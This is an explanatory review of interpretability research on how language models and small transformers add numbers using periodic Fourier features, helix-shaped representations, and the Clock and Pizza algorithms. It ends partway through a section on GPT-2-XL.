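# Fourier features and helix-shaped number representations behind addition in language models

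## Tokens, vectors and periodic codes for numbers

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs arithmetic into the network, yet a moderately sized model usually completes "15+93=" with 108. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have studied addition closely because the answer is easy to check but the network still has to compute it.

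Researchers have found that neural networks store whole numbers partly as positions on circles. The positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. Researchers first found this in small networks trained only to do arithmetic with remainders, and later in general language models. Several groups argue that the models add two numbers by combining their positions, much as one adds five hours to nine o'clock on a clock face. Others argue instead that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small units that each respond to a simple pattern in the two numbers or in their sum.

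### From prompt to answer

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each prompt had the form "Output ONLY a number. 15+93=", and GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A number token stands for an entire number, so 93 enters the model as one unit rather than as a 9 followed by a 3. Single tokens cover numbers up to 520 in GPT-2-XL, 361 in GPT-J (for numbers with a space in front) and 999 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemma 2 9B splits every number into digits. Most of the research uses numbers in the single-token range, where the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

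The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 values in the case of GPT-J. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position, and each layer does so only by addition:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. Since it is a plain sum, researchers can ask how much any one component contributed to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name this additive structure as a main reason why transformers are suited to this kind of analysis. Nearly all current language models are transformers.

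Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions, and it consists of heads, 16 per layer in GPT-J. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, multiplies their vectors by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream. In the example, the vector at "=" initially contains no information about 15 or 93, so attention heads have to bring information about both numbers there.

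The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of values (16,384 in GPT-J), applies a nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each of the 16,384 hidden units is a neuron. The nonlinear step matters for addition on circles because the cosine of a sum of two angles depends on products of their sines and cosines, which adding two vectors does not produce.

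The model predicts the answer at the last token, here "=". It multiplies the final vector at that position by a matrix with one row for every vocabulary item, which gives each item a score called a logit. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-J gets the sum right if the token for 108 has the highest logit. Researchers can also apply the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, or to the output of a single MLP, to see which numbers score highest there. This method, called the logit lens, is the starting point for *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). It can mislead in early layers, where the vectors may not have the same format as the final vector.

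### Residues, periods and spectra

The residue of a number mod T is its remainder after division by T. For example, 108 has residue 0 mod 2, 3 mod 5, 8 mod 10 and 8 mod 100. In decimal notation, the residue mod 10 is the last digit and the residue mod 100 is the last two digits. A function that depends only on a number's residue mod T repeats every T numbers. Its period is T and its frequency is 1/T, the fraction of a cycle that each step of 1 covers.

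To look for such repetition inside a model, researchers line up its vectors for the numbers 0 to N−1 and treat each coordinate as a signal running along the number line. The discrete Fourier transform splits the signal into waves. In the form that Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, use, with v(n) for the vector of the number n,

F(k) = (1/√N) · Σ v(n) · exp(−2πi·kn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N−1.

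F(k) measures how closely the vectors follow a wave that completes k cycles over the N numbers, giving it a period of N/k. Its squared size, summed over all coordinates, is the power at that period. A Fourier spike is a period with clearly higher power than nearby periods.

The choice of N can change which periods show a spike. A period falls exactly on one of the tested waves only if it divides N. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a spike at period 2 when they analysed GPT-J's vectors for 360 numbers, but not for 361. They call this sensitivity a limitation and rely on other tests as evidence for period 2.

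A pattern can also repeat every 10 numbers without being a smooth wave. For example, a coordinate might equal 1 for numbers ending in 8 and 0 for all others. The Fourier transform breaks it into waves of frequency 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. These frequencies are called harmonics of 1/10 because they are whole-number multiples of it. Zhou and colleagues find spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of GPT-2-XL, and all four are harmonics of a single pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The spikes show that the vectors are sensitive to the last digit, but either a few smooth waves or a set of separate digit detectors could produce them.

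### A number as a set of angles

To place n on a circle of period T, go round by 360·n/T degrees. The point has the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). If a model's vectors contain a pair of directions along which n appears as these two values, the model has a Fourier feature of period T. For the example sum, the angles on four circles are:

| Number | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
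| 15 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 54° |
| 93 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 334.8° |
| 108 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 28.8° |

In every column the angles of 15 and 93 add up to the angle of 108, after subtracting a full turn where the total reaches 360°. The Clock algorithm is addition by this route: add the angles on one or more circles, then find the number that sits at the resulting angles. (The circle of period 2 is a circle in name only. Whole numbers occupy just two opposite points on it, one for even and one for odd.)

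Circles alone do not show that 93 is larger than 15, so Kantamneni and Tegmark describe number vectors as a generalized helix. With a single period T, this is an ordinary helix, shaped like a spiral staircase. As n increases, the point for n goes around the circle once every T numbers and moves steadily along a straight line. Each additional period adds a circle in its own pair of directions, and all the circles share the same line. Four periods therefore give nine components, two for each circle and one for the line.

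### Reading the number back

Suppose the last token now holds the right angles for 108 on all four circles. The model still has to turn them into one answer. A simple way is to score every candidate c against the true value n by

score(c) = Σ cos(2π(c−n)/T), summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each term is 1 if the candidate's point coincides with the stored point on that circle and −1 if it lies opposite. The term equals the dot product of the two points, and logits are also computed as dot products. A final matrix whose rows contain the candidates' points would therefore compute the score directly.

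| Candidate when n = 108 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 107 or 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 103 or 113 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 98 or 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 58 or 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The immediate neighbours, 107 and 109, score much lower. Candidates ten away score only 0.19 below the true value, and that whole difference comes from the circle of period 100, so a little noise there could put them ahead. A model that chooses its answers this way should mostly miss by 10 when it errs. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. The score is symmetrical, so it cannot explain the surplus of low answers, which they attribute to a general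 bias in the logits towards smaller numbers. These errors do not prove that the model uses circles, because a model that computed tens and units separately and got the tens wrong would make the same mistakes.

108 and 8 tie exactly because all four periods divide 100, so the circles together determine only the last two digits. Two numbers below 100 can add up to 198, so something else must supply the rough size of the answer, either a linear component or a wave with a period well above 100. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found this ambiguity in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model had computed "six months after August" as 6 + 8, they copied part of its internal state into an ordinary addition prompt. This raised the probability of both 14 and 114 as answers. They suggest this happens because questions about months never require a hundreds digit.

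The signal for size can be crude if it is only used to distinguish answers a hundred apart, but it would have to be extremely precise to give the answer on its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, and the fit was very good (R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect). Yet when they added numbers by adding positions along this line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

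Precision also explains why several circles work better than one. On the circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers lie 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of more than 1.8 degrees gives the wrong number. On the circle of period 10 they lie 36 degrees apart, so the last digit can be read correctly with any error below 18 degrees. Once the last digit is known, only ten numbers remain possible. These lie 36 degrees apart on the large circle, so its angle can also be off by almost 18 degrees, ten times the error it tolerates alone.

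Periods 2 and 5 add a further margin, even though the last digit already determines both residues. Without the period-2 term, 108's lead in the score over its neighbours shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the Llama 3.1 8B work for general readers, treats why the model needs the small circles as a partly open question but favours this explanation. An experiment by Feucht and colleagues fits the explanation, because switching off two neurons that track odd and even moved probability from the right answer to neighbours of the wrong parity.

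Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL further on addition, then removed long and short waves separately. The model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 without the long waves in the MLP outputs, and by less than 6 without the short waves in the attention outputs. This is what one would expect if long waves set the answer's approximate size and short waves set its residue.

### Correlational and causal evidence

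A spectrum is computed from a model's vectors without intervening on its computation, so it gives only correlational evidence. It can reveal a pattern, but not whether the model uses that pattern to add. A spike at period T also doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can read the residue mod T from the vectors. Fu and colleagues proved that some power at period T or its harmonics is necessary for this, but that no amount of such power is sufficient.

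Their construction places each number n = r + mT at position A·r + B·m on a line, where r is the residue and m counts complete blocks of T. The constant A alone determines the spike, so increasing B leaves the spike unchanged but interleaves numbers with different residues until a linear classifier does hardly better than guessing. The same mismatch occurs in practice. A count of how often each number appears in the training text has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, even though no model is involved.

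A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a given quantity, such as n mod 10 or the sine and cosine of an angle, from a language model's internal vectors. If the probe works on numbers outside its training set, the vectors contain that information in an accessible form. However, a very flexible probe can succeed by computing the quantity itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

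Later layers may not use information that a probe can read from a vector, and they may use information that a probe misses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. A probe could read the count from some final-layer vectors, but replacing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In middle layers, replacing certain vectors flipped the answer, although probes recovered little from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and intervention experiments to confirm them.

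Activation patching is the most common intervention. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "15+93=", and save the vector at the token 15 in some layer. They then run a corrupted prompt, such as "22+93=", replace the vector at 22 in the same layer with the saved one, and measure how far the logit of 108 rises. A large rise means that the saved vector carried the information about 15 that the model needed. Researchers can also insert an idealised vector, such as the point a fitted helix assigns to 15. If the answer recovers almost as well, the helix captures most of what the model uses for this task.

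Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching clean vectors into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted vectors into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two components can each do the job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly dismiss both. Restoring one component also has no effect when the job needs both. A patch traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the pair above can locate information about the first number but not the components that detect an addition problem. The result holds only for prompts like those in the test.

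Ablation means removing a component or direction, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and measuring the damage. Heavy damage suggests that the model needs the removed part. However, a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Using the average reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because backup components sometimes take over when it is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, though the remaining damage is usually still large enough to notice.

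In steering, researchers write a value they choose into the model. Feucht and colleagues changed the angles on several circles at once, so that the internal sum for "four months after March" was 6 instead of 7, and checked whether the answer moved from July to June. Such a shift is good evidence that the angles influence the output, since a pattern with no causal role would not move the answer to the predicted month. Their steering used circles at ten times their natural radius, and they infer that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

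All these interventions are better at locating a representation than at explaining how the model computes it. A patch can show that a helix for 108 at the last token is enough to produce the answer 108, without showing what operation the earlier layers used to compute that helix from 15 and 93. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran patches of this kind on GPT-J but could not isolate that operation.

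## Small transformers trained on modular addition

The operation is easier to follow in small transformers that do only modular addition. Such a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p−1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, for example, 70 + 60 gives 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs for this p, so researchers can train the network on some and test it on all the others.

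Researchers found the circles while studying grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A small network soon answers every training question correctly but fails on the rest, and it gets those right only much later, often abruptly. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied how the embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to its input tokens before any layer changes them, develop during this delay. They trained a transformer on addition mod 53 and projected its 256-dimensional embeddings onto the two directions in which they varied most. When the network had only memorized its training questions, the projection showed no pattern. By the time it answered all unseen questions correctly, the 53 points lay on a circle.

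Liu and colleagues note that a projection can miss structure, so the shapeless early picture does not prove that the embeddings had none. When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the final directions, part of the pattern was already there. The circle also does not show what the later layers do with it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked this out for one network from its weights.

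### The Clock, step by step

Nanda and colleagues' transformer has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP with 512 neurons, and a residual stream of 128 values. The neurons are ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Each prompt consists of the tokens a, b and "=", and the answer appears at "=". They trained the network on 30% of the questions mod 113, or about 3,830 questions, for 40,000 passes through the training set. At each step they applied weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly.

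On a circle of frequency k, the numbers 0 to 112 go round k times, so the period is 113/k. The angle of a is w·a, with w = 2πk/113. The trained network relies on only five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. The periods range from about 8.1 down to 2.2. For each key frequency the network does the following:

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
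2. The attention layer and the MLP combine these according to the angle-addition identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. The final matrices score every candidate c by
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
4. The logit of c is the sum of these scores over the five frequencies.

Only step 2 multiplies one computed quantity by another, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) in step 3 are fixed weights.

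Take 70 + 60 at frequency 14. After subtracting whole turns, 70 sits at 242.1° and 60 at 156.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60. The first identity gives

(−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786,

and the second gives 0.619. These are the coordinates of the angle 38.2°, which is where 17 sits on this circle. The next table adds up the scores for some candidates, with equal weight for each frequency (the trained network weights them somewhat unequally).

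| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 16 or 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 9 or 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14 alone, 9 and 25 score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 17, because the wave repeats roughly every eight numbers. At the other frequencies, different wrong answers come close. Only 17 scores 1 on all five, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, reach little more than half its total.

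Several measurements indicate that the network works this way. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the matrices after the neurons into a single map from neurons to logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce this map with an error below 0.55% of its size. When they projected the neuron activations onto these directions, a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance along each one, as the second step requires. Most individual neurons also depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance.

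Ablations provide causal evidence that the network relies on the key frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits sharply increased the loss, a measure of how little probability the network gives to the right answers, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, although it was already close to zero. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations gave stronger evidence, because the network then did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

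In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained 100 transformers of the same size on addition, subtraction and related tasks mod 113, with two separate sets of number tokens. Removing the Fourier directions they had identified cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every network.

### From memorized answers to circles

Nanda and colleagues computed two modified losses throughout training to find out when the algorithm forms. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, which shows how well the circular algorithm does by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on its training questions, which shows how well it does from memory.

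Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is memorizing answers without using the circles. From then until about epoch 9,400, performance on both training and unseen questions barely changes, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, which means the circular algorithm is gradually replacing memorization. Accuracy on unseen questions jumps only in a third phase, up to about epoch 14,000, after the circular algorithm has formed and while weight decay removes what is left of the memorized answers.

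Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions). They suggest that weight decay favours the circular algorithm because it needs smaller weights than memorization. But Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained both grokking and periodic weights in a simpler network with plain gradient descent and no regularization. Adding weight decay sped up grokking and reduced the training data it required.

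### Adding without multiplying: the Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply a value from a by a value from b. Attention can help, because a head multiplies the vectors it reads by weights that depend on the numbers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares a standard transformer with one that can't use attention this way because its attention weights are fixed at a constant. In that network, only the sum of the two numbers' vectors reaches the MLP. Both networks learned addition mod 59 perfectly and arranged their embeddings in circles, but they added in different ways.

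The network with constant attention works with the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies toward two o'clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies toward eight o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 mod 12, but their midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre. Any pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line. The Pizza algorithm gets its name from the narrow, slice-shaped sectors around these lines.

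Doubling the angle of the midpoint merges the two ends of a line: two o'clock becomes four o'clock, and eight o'clock becomes sixteen, which is also four. An MLP can do this without multiplying a by b, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons are enough to produce an absolute value. The resulting score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the distance between a and b, which is the algorithm's main weakness. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre of the circle, so the midpoint can't be used to identify the sum. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, but pairs that come close still get very small scores. Using several circles with different frequencies compensates for this, because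 a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to the vector for a and to the vector for b affect a logit. If the logit depends only on the sum of the vectors, the effects are identical. In the Clock they generally differ, because the effect of changing a depends on b. Distance irrelevance is low if the logit of the correct answer depends mainly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to their first six principal components, which form three circles.

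| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the network with constant attention got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for particular values of a − b. In this condition, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

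Some networks fall between the Clock and the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixes of constant and standard attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza, and those with mostly standard attention learned the Clock. The transition was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of standard attention to learn the Clock. Some networks near the transition may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

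Neither algorithm is inevitable, however. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict. It required the first four principal components to be almost pure waves, so a network could fail it and still have periodic features. Some of the networks that failed arranged their numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used. Deeper transformers met the criterion less often, so results from one-layer networks are an uncertain guide to language models with dozens of layers.

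### How an MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues fed in every pair of numbers and looked at the outputs, which established that the MLP doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons do this. They trained transformers on addition mod 59 with constant attention and found that almost every neuron handles one main frequency. Each neuron also has its own phase φ, an offset that sets the angle at which it responds most strongly. The neuron's weights on the candidate answers also follow a wave, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ.

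Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ therefore adds to the logit of c

ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ).

If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over many neurons approximates an integral, and the integral has a simple value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The doubling comes from the ReLU, which cuts off the lower half of a cosine wave and so creates a component at twice the original frequency. The output weights, with their doubled phases, pick out this component, while the other components cancel over a full circle of phases. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve.

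In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. They also derived an upper limit for this error from the weights, without running the network on every input. The limit was 48% to 70%, which is loose but enough to guarantee that the integral describes part of the computation for all inputs. Of 151 networks with different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all neurons. In those 100 networks, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles.

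In the same study, the Clock formula fitted the main network's final logits better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though constant attention prevents the network from running the Clock. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice its main one. This second frequency adds to the right answer's score exactly when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, where the Pizza score is weakest. Together, the two contributions depend much less on a − b than the Pizza score alone, so logits that match the Clock formula are weak evidence that a network computes them by the Clock's steps.

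### Why training produces waves

Gromov approached the matter from the other direction and wrote down weights that solve the task. His network has no attention. It has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, and every weight is a cosine. A neuron with frequency k responds to a and b with

[cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)]²

and passes its value on to candidate c with the weight cos(wc + φ₃). Multiplying out the square produces, among other terms, the product 2·cos(wa + φ₁)·cos(wb + φ₂), which equals

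cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

Multiplying the first of these cosines, which contains the sum a+b, by the output weight gives a term proportional to cos(w(a+b−c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). Gromov chooses φ₁ and φ₂ at random and sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so the phases cancel in this term. When c is the correct answer, the term then has the same value in every neuron and adds up across the network. The other terms keep their random phases and largely cancel, more completely as the number of neurons grows. When Gromov trained such networks on addition mod 97, the weights became periodic and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, as in the formula.

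This shows that waves are sufficient and that training finds them, but other weights might work equally well. Morwani and colleagues proved a stronger result for the same type of network in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). A network's margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over the best wrong answer on any question. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem as follows: any network with at least 4(p−1) squaring neurons that achieves the largest possible margin must consist of single-frequency cosine neurons that obey Gromov's phase condition. The theorem limits the size of the weights, because scaling them up would otherwise increase the margin indefinitely. If training favours large margins, the task itself explains why the waves appear.

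The theorem also requires such a network to use every frequency, which would be 56 for p = 113, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that in earlier work one-layer MLPs learned all the frequencies and one-layer transformers learned far fewer. So the theorem explains the shape of the neurons well, but not the small number of circles in transformers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still treats it as an open question why a network that sees only right answers arrives at this particular representation. It points to work in which weight decay pushes the embeddings into circles or grids by keeping the final layer from fitting each pair separately.

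### One algorithm or several, and the case of multiplication

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the other known solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem states that a number's residues for several moduli, no two of which share a factor, determine the number up to the product of the moduli. Since 113 is prime, addition mod 113 can't be split exactly into additions with smaller moduli, but a circle can give an approximate residue for a smaller modulus. In the example above, the circle of frequency 14 nearly repeats every eight numbers, so it gives an approximate residue mod 8, and the other four circles give different approximate residues. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza compute each residue differently but combine the residues in the same way.

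Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the analysis from modular addition to networks that learn other group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of objects (permutations) into one. They propose that the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and finds the candidate answer whose inverse undoes the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure reduces to the Clock.

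Multiplication looked like an exception for some time. Gromov found no formula for it, and Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that transformers trained on it used all frequencies instead of a few. Nguyen (2026) traced this in *The Discrete-Log Clock* to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers before taking the Fourier transform. For a prime modulus, the powers of a suitable number run through all residues except zero. With modulus 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. A number's position in this list is its discrete logarithm, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the numbers. The number 2 is in second place and 6 is in third, so their product is in fifth place, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves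 remainder 5 when divided by 7. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) had already derived a formula for multiplication that contained this logarithm in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*.

Nguyen trained Nanda and colleagues' architecture on multiplication mod 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the embeddings had no spikes in their spectrum, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. With the numbers ordered by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons were each tuned to a single one. The same pattern appeared for ten prime moduli and in about 80% of random starting points. Nguyen's evidence consists of spectra and activation patterns, without ablations, so it supports the Clock for multiplication less firmly than Nanda and colleagues' tests support it for addition. In studies of language models too, a flat spectrum can mean that the researcher has put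 the numbers in the wrong order.

If the modulus is not prime, multiplying by a number that shares a factor with it cannot be undone, and the powers of a single number no longer include every nonzero number. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer trained on multiplication mod 165 sorts the numbers into classes by the factor they share with 165. Within each of the larger classes, a few frequencies account for over 94% of the variation in the embeddings.

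Transformers also use this mechanism when the sums are written in a different format. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sums mod 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, as in "b=17, b+19". The attention layers look up the value of b, and the same MLP does the addition whether a number is given directly or through a letter. Run separately on every pair of numbers, the MLP was right 99.94% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a network that generates images of the answers from images of the numbers relies on the same trigonometric identities.

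### What changes with ordinary addition

The angle-addition identities hold for any two numbers, so a language model could also use them for 15 + 93. Circles alone are enough for modular addition, but ordinary sums do not wrap around and also require a signal for size. When Liu and colleagues trained a toy network that adds two embeddings and passes the result to an MLP, the embeddings formed a circle for modular addition but a straight line for ordinary addition of small numbers. The line is sufficient there because 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 land on the same point, so a network that has learned one sum can also produce the other without learning it separately. A line would also be useful to a language model, so the circles in its number vectors need a further explanation.

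Addition mod 113 does not favour any frequency over another. Riemenschneider and Frank calculate that the numbers can be relabelled in 12,656 ways, for instance by multiplying them all by 14, without making any sum wrong. Multiplying by 14 turns a circle of frequency 1 into one of frequency 14. This freedom is reflected in Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, whose key frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values. When Riemenschneider and Frank also asked for the larger of the two numbers, only the original labelling remained valid. In pretrained language models, by contrast, periods such as 2, 5 and 10 recur. These fit decimal notation, which plays no part in the modular task. Experiments that train models from scratch on ordinary addition can test where such periods come from.

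The small networks also learn only one task. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on the same 3,830 questions 40,000 times, with strong weight decay, and it could use all its neurons for them. They point out that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that analyzing even their one-layer model took a lot of manual work. A language model also processes numbers as dates, prices and page numbers, and the layers that add numbers have to process the surrounding text too. Kantamneni and Tegmark's proposal that GPT-J adds using the Clock algorithm therefore depends on evidence from GPT-J itself.

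## GPT-2-XL: adding with waves of long and short period

The first detailed evidence that a model trained on ordinary text adds with periodic features came from GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its largest number token is 520, so Zhou and colleagues used only numbers up to 260 to keep every sum within one token. They put each pair of numbers into one of five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93", fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 27,400 of these questions, and tested it on another 3,420. It answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly, making about nine errors.

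A model that almost never fails is easier to study, but the results describe GPT-2-XL after extra training on addition problems, not the version OpenAI released.

### From a rough answer to an exact one

Zhou and colleagues first applied the logit lens to the residual stream after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest logit is rarely the right answer but is often within 10 of it. Exact answers appear only in later layers.

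They see this gradual approach as evidence against memorization. If the model had memorized the sums, one would expect some layer to produce the answer in a single step. Earlier research found an MLP that does this when a model names a country's capital. The model's accuracy on test pairs that were not in the fine-tuning data is probably better evidence, because the logit lens can mislead before the final layers.

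Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the outputs of single layers. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 raises the logits of numbers with the same residue as 108 mod 5 and mod 10, and the MLP in layer 45 also distinguishes numbers by their residue mod 10. Most MLPs also give higher logits to numbers near 108 than to distant ones. Zhou and colleagues call raising numbers with the right residue "classification" and raising numbers close to the answer "approximation".

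### How five waves pick out 108

The Fourier transform makes this distinction measurable. The signal here is the list of logits that a layer gives to the numbers 0 to 520 for one prompt, rather than a coordinate of the number vectors. The k-th wave has a period of 520/k, from 520 for k = 1 down to 2 for k = 260. Its phase determines which numbers' logits it raises. For example, a wave of period 10 with a peak at 108 raises the logits of all numbers ending in 8.

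Zhou and colleagues averaged these spectra over all test questions for the last 15 layers. Attention and MLP outputs both have spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, the same periods as in the model's number embeddings. Only the MLP outputs have strong waves with long periods as well.

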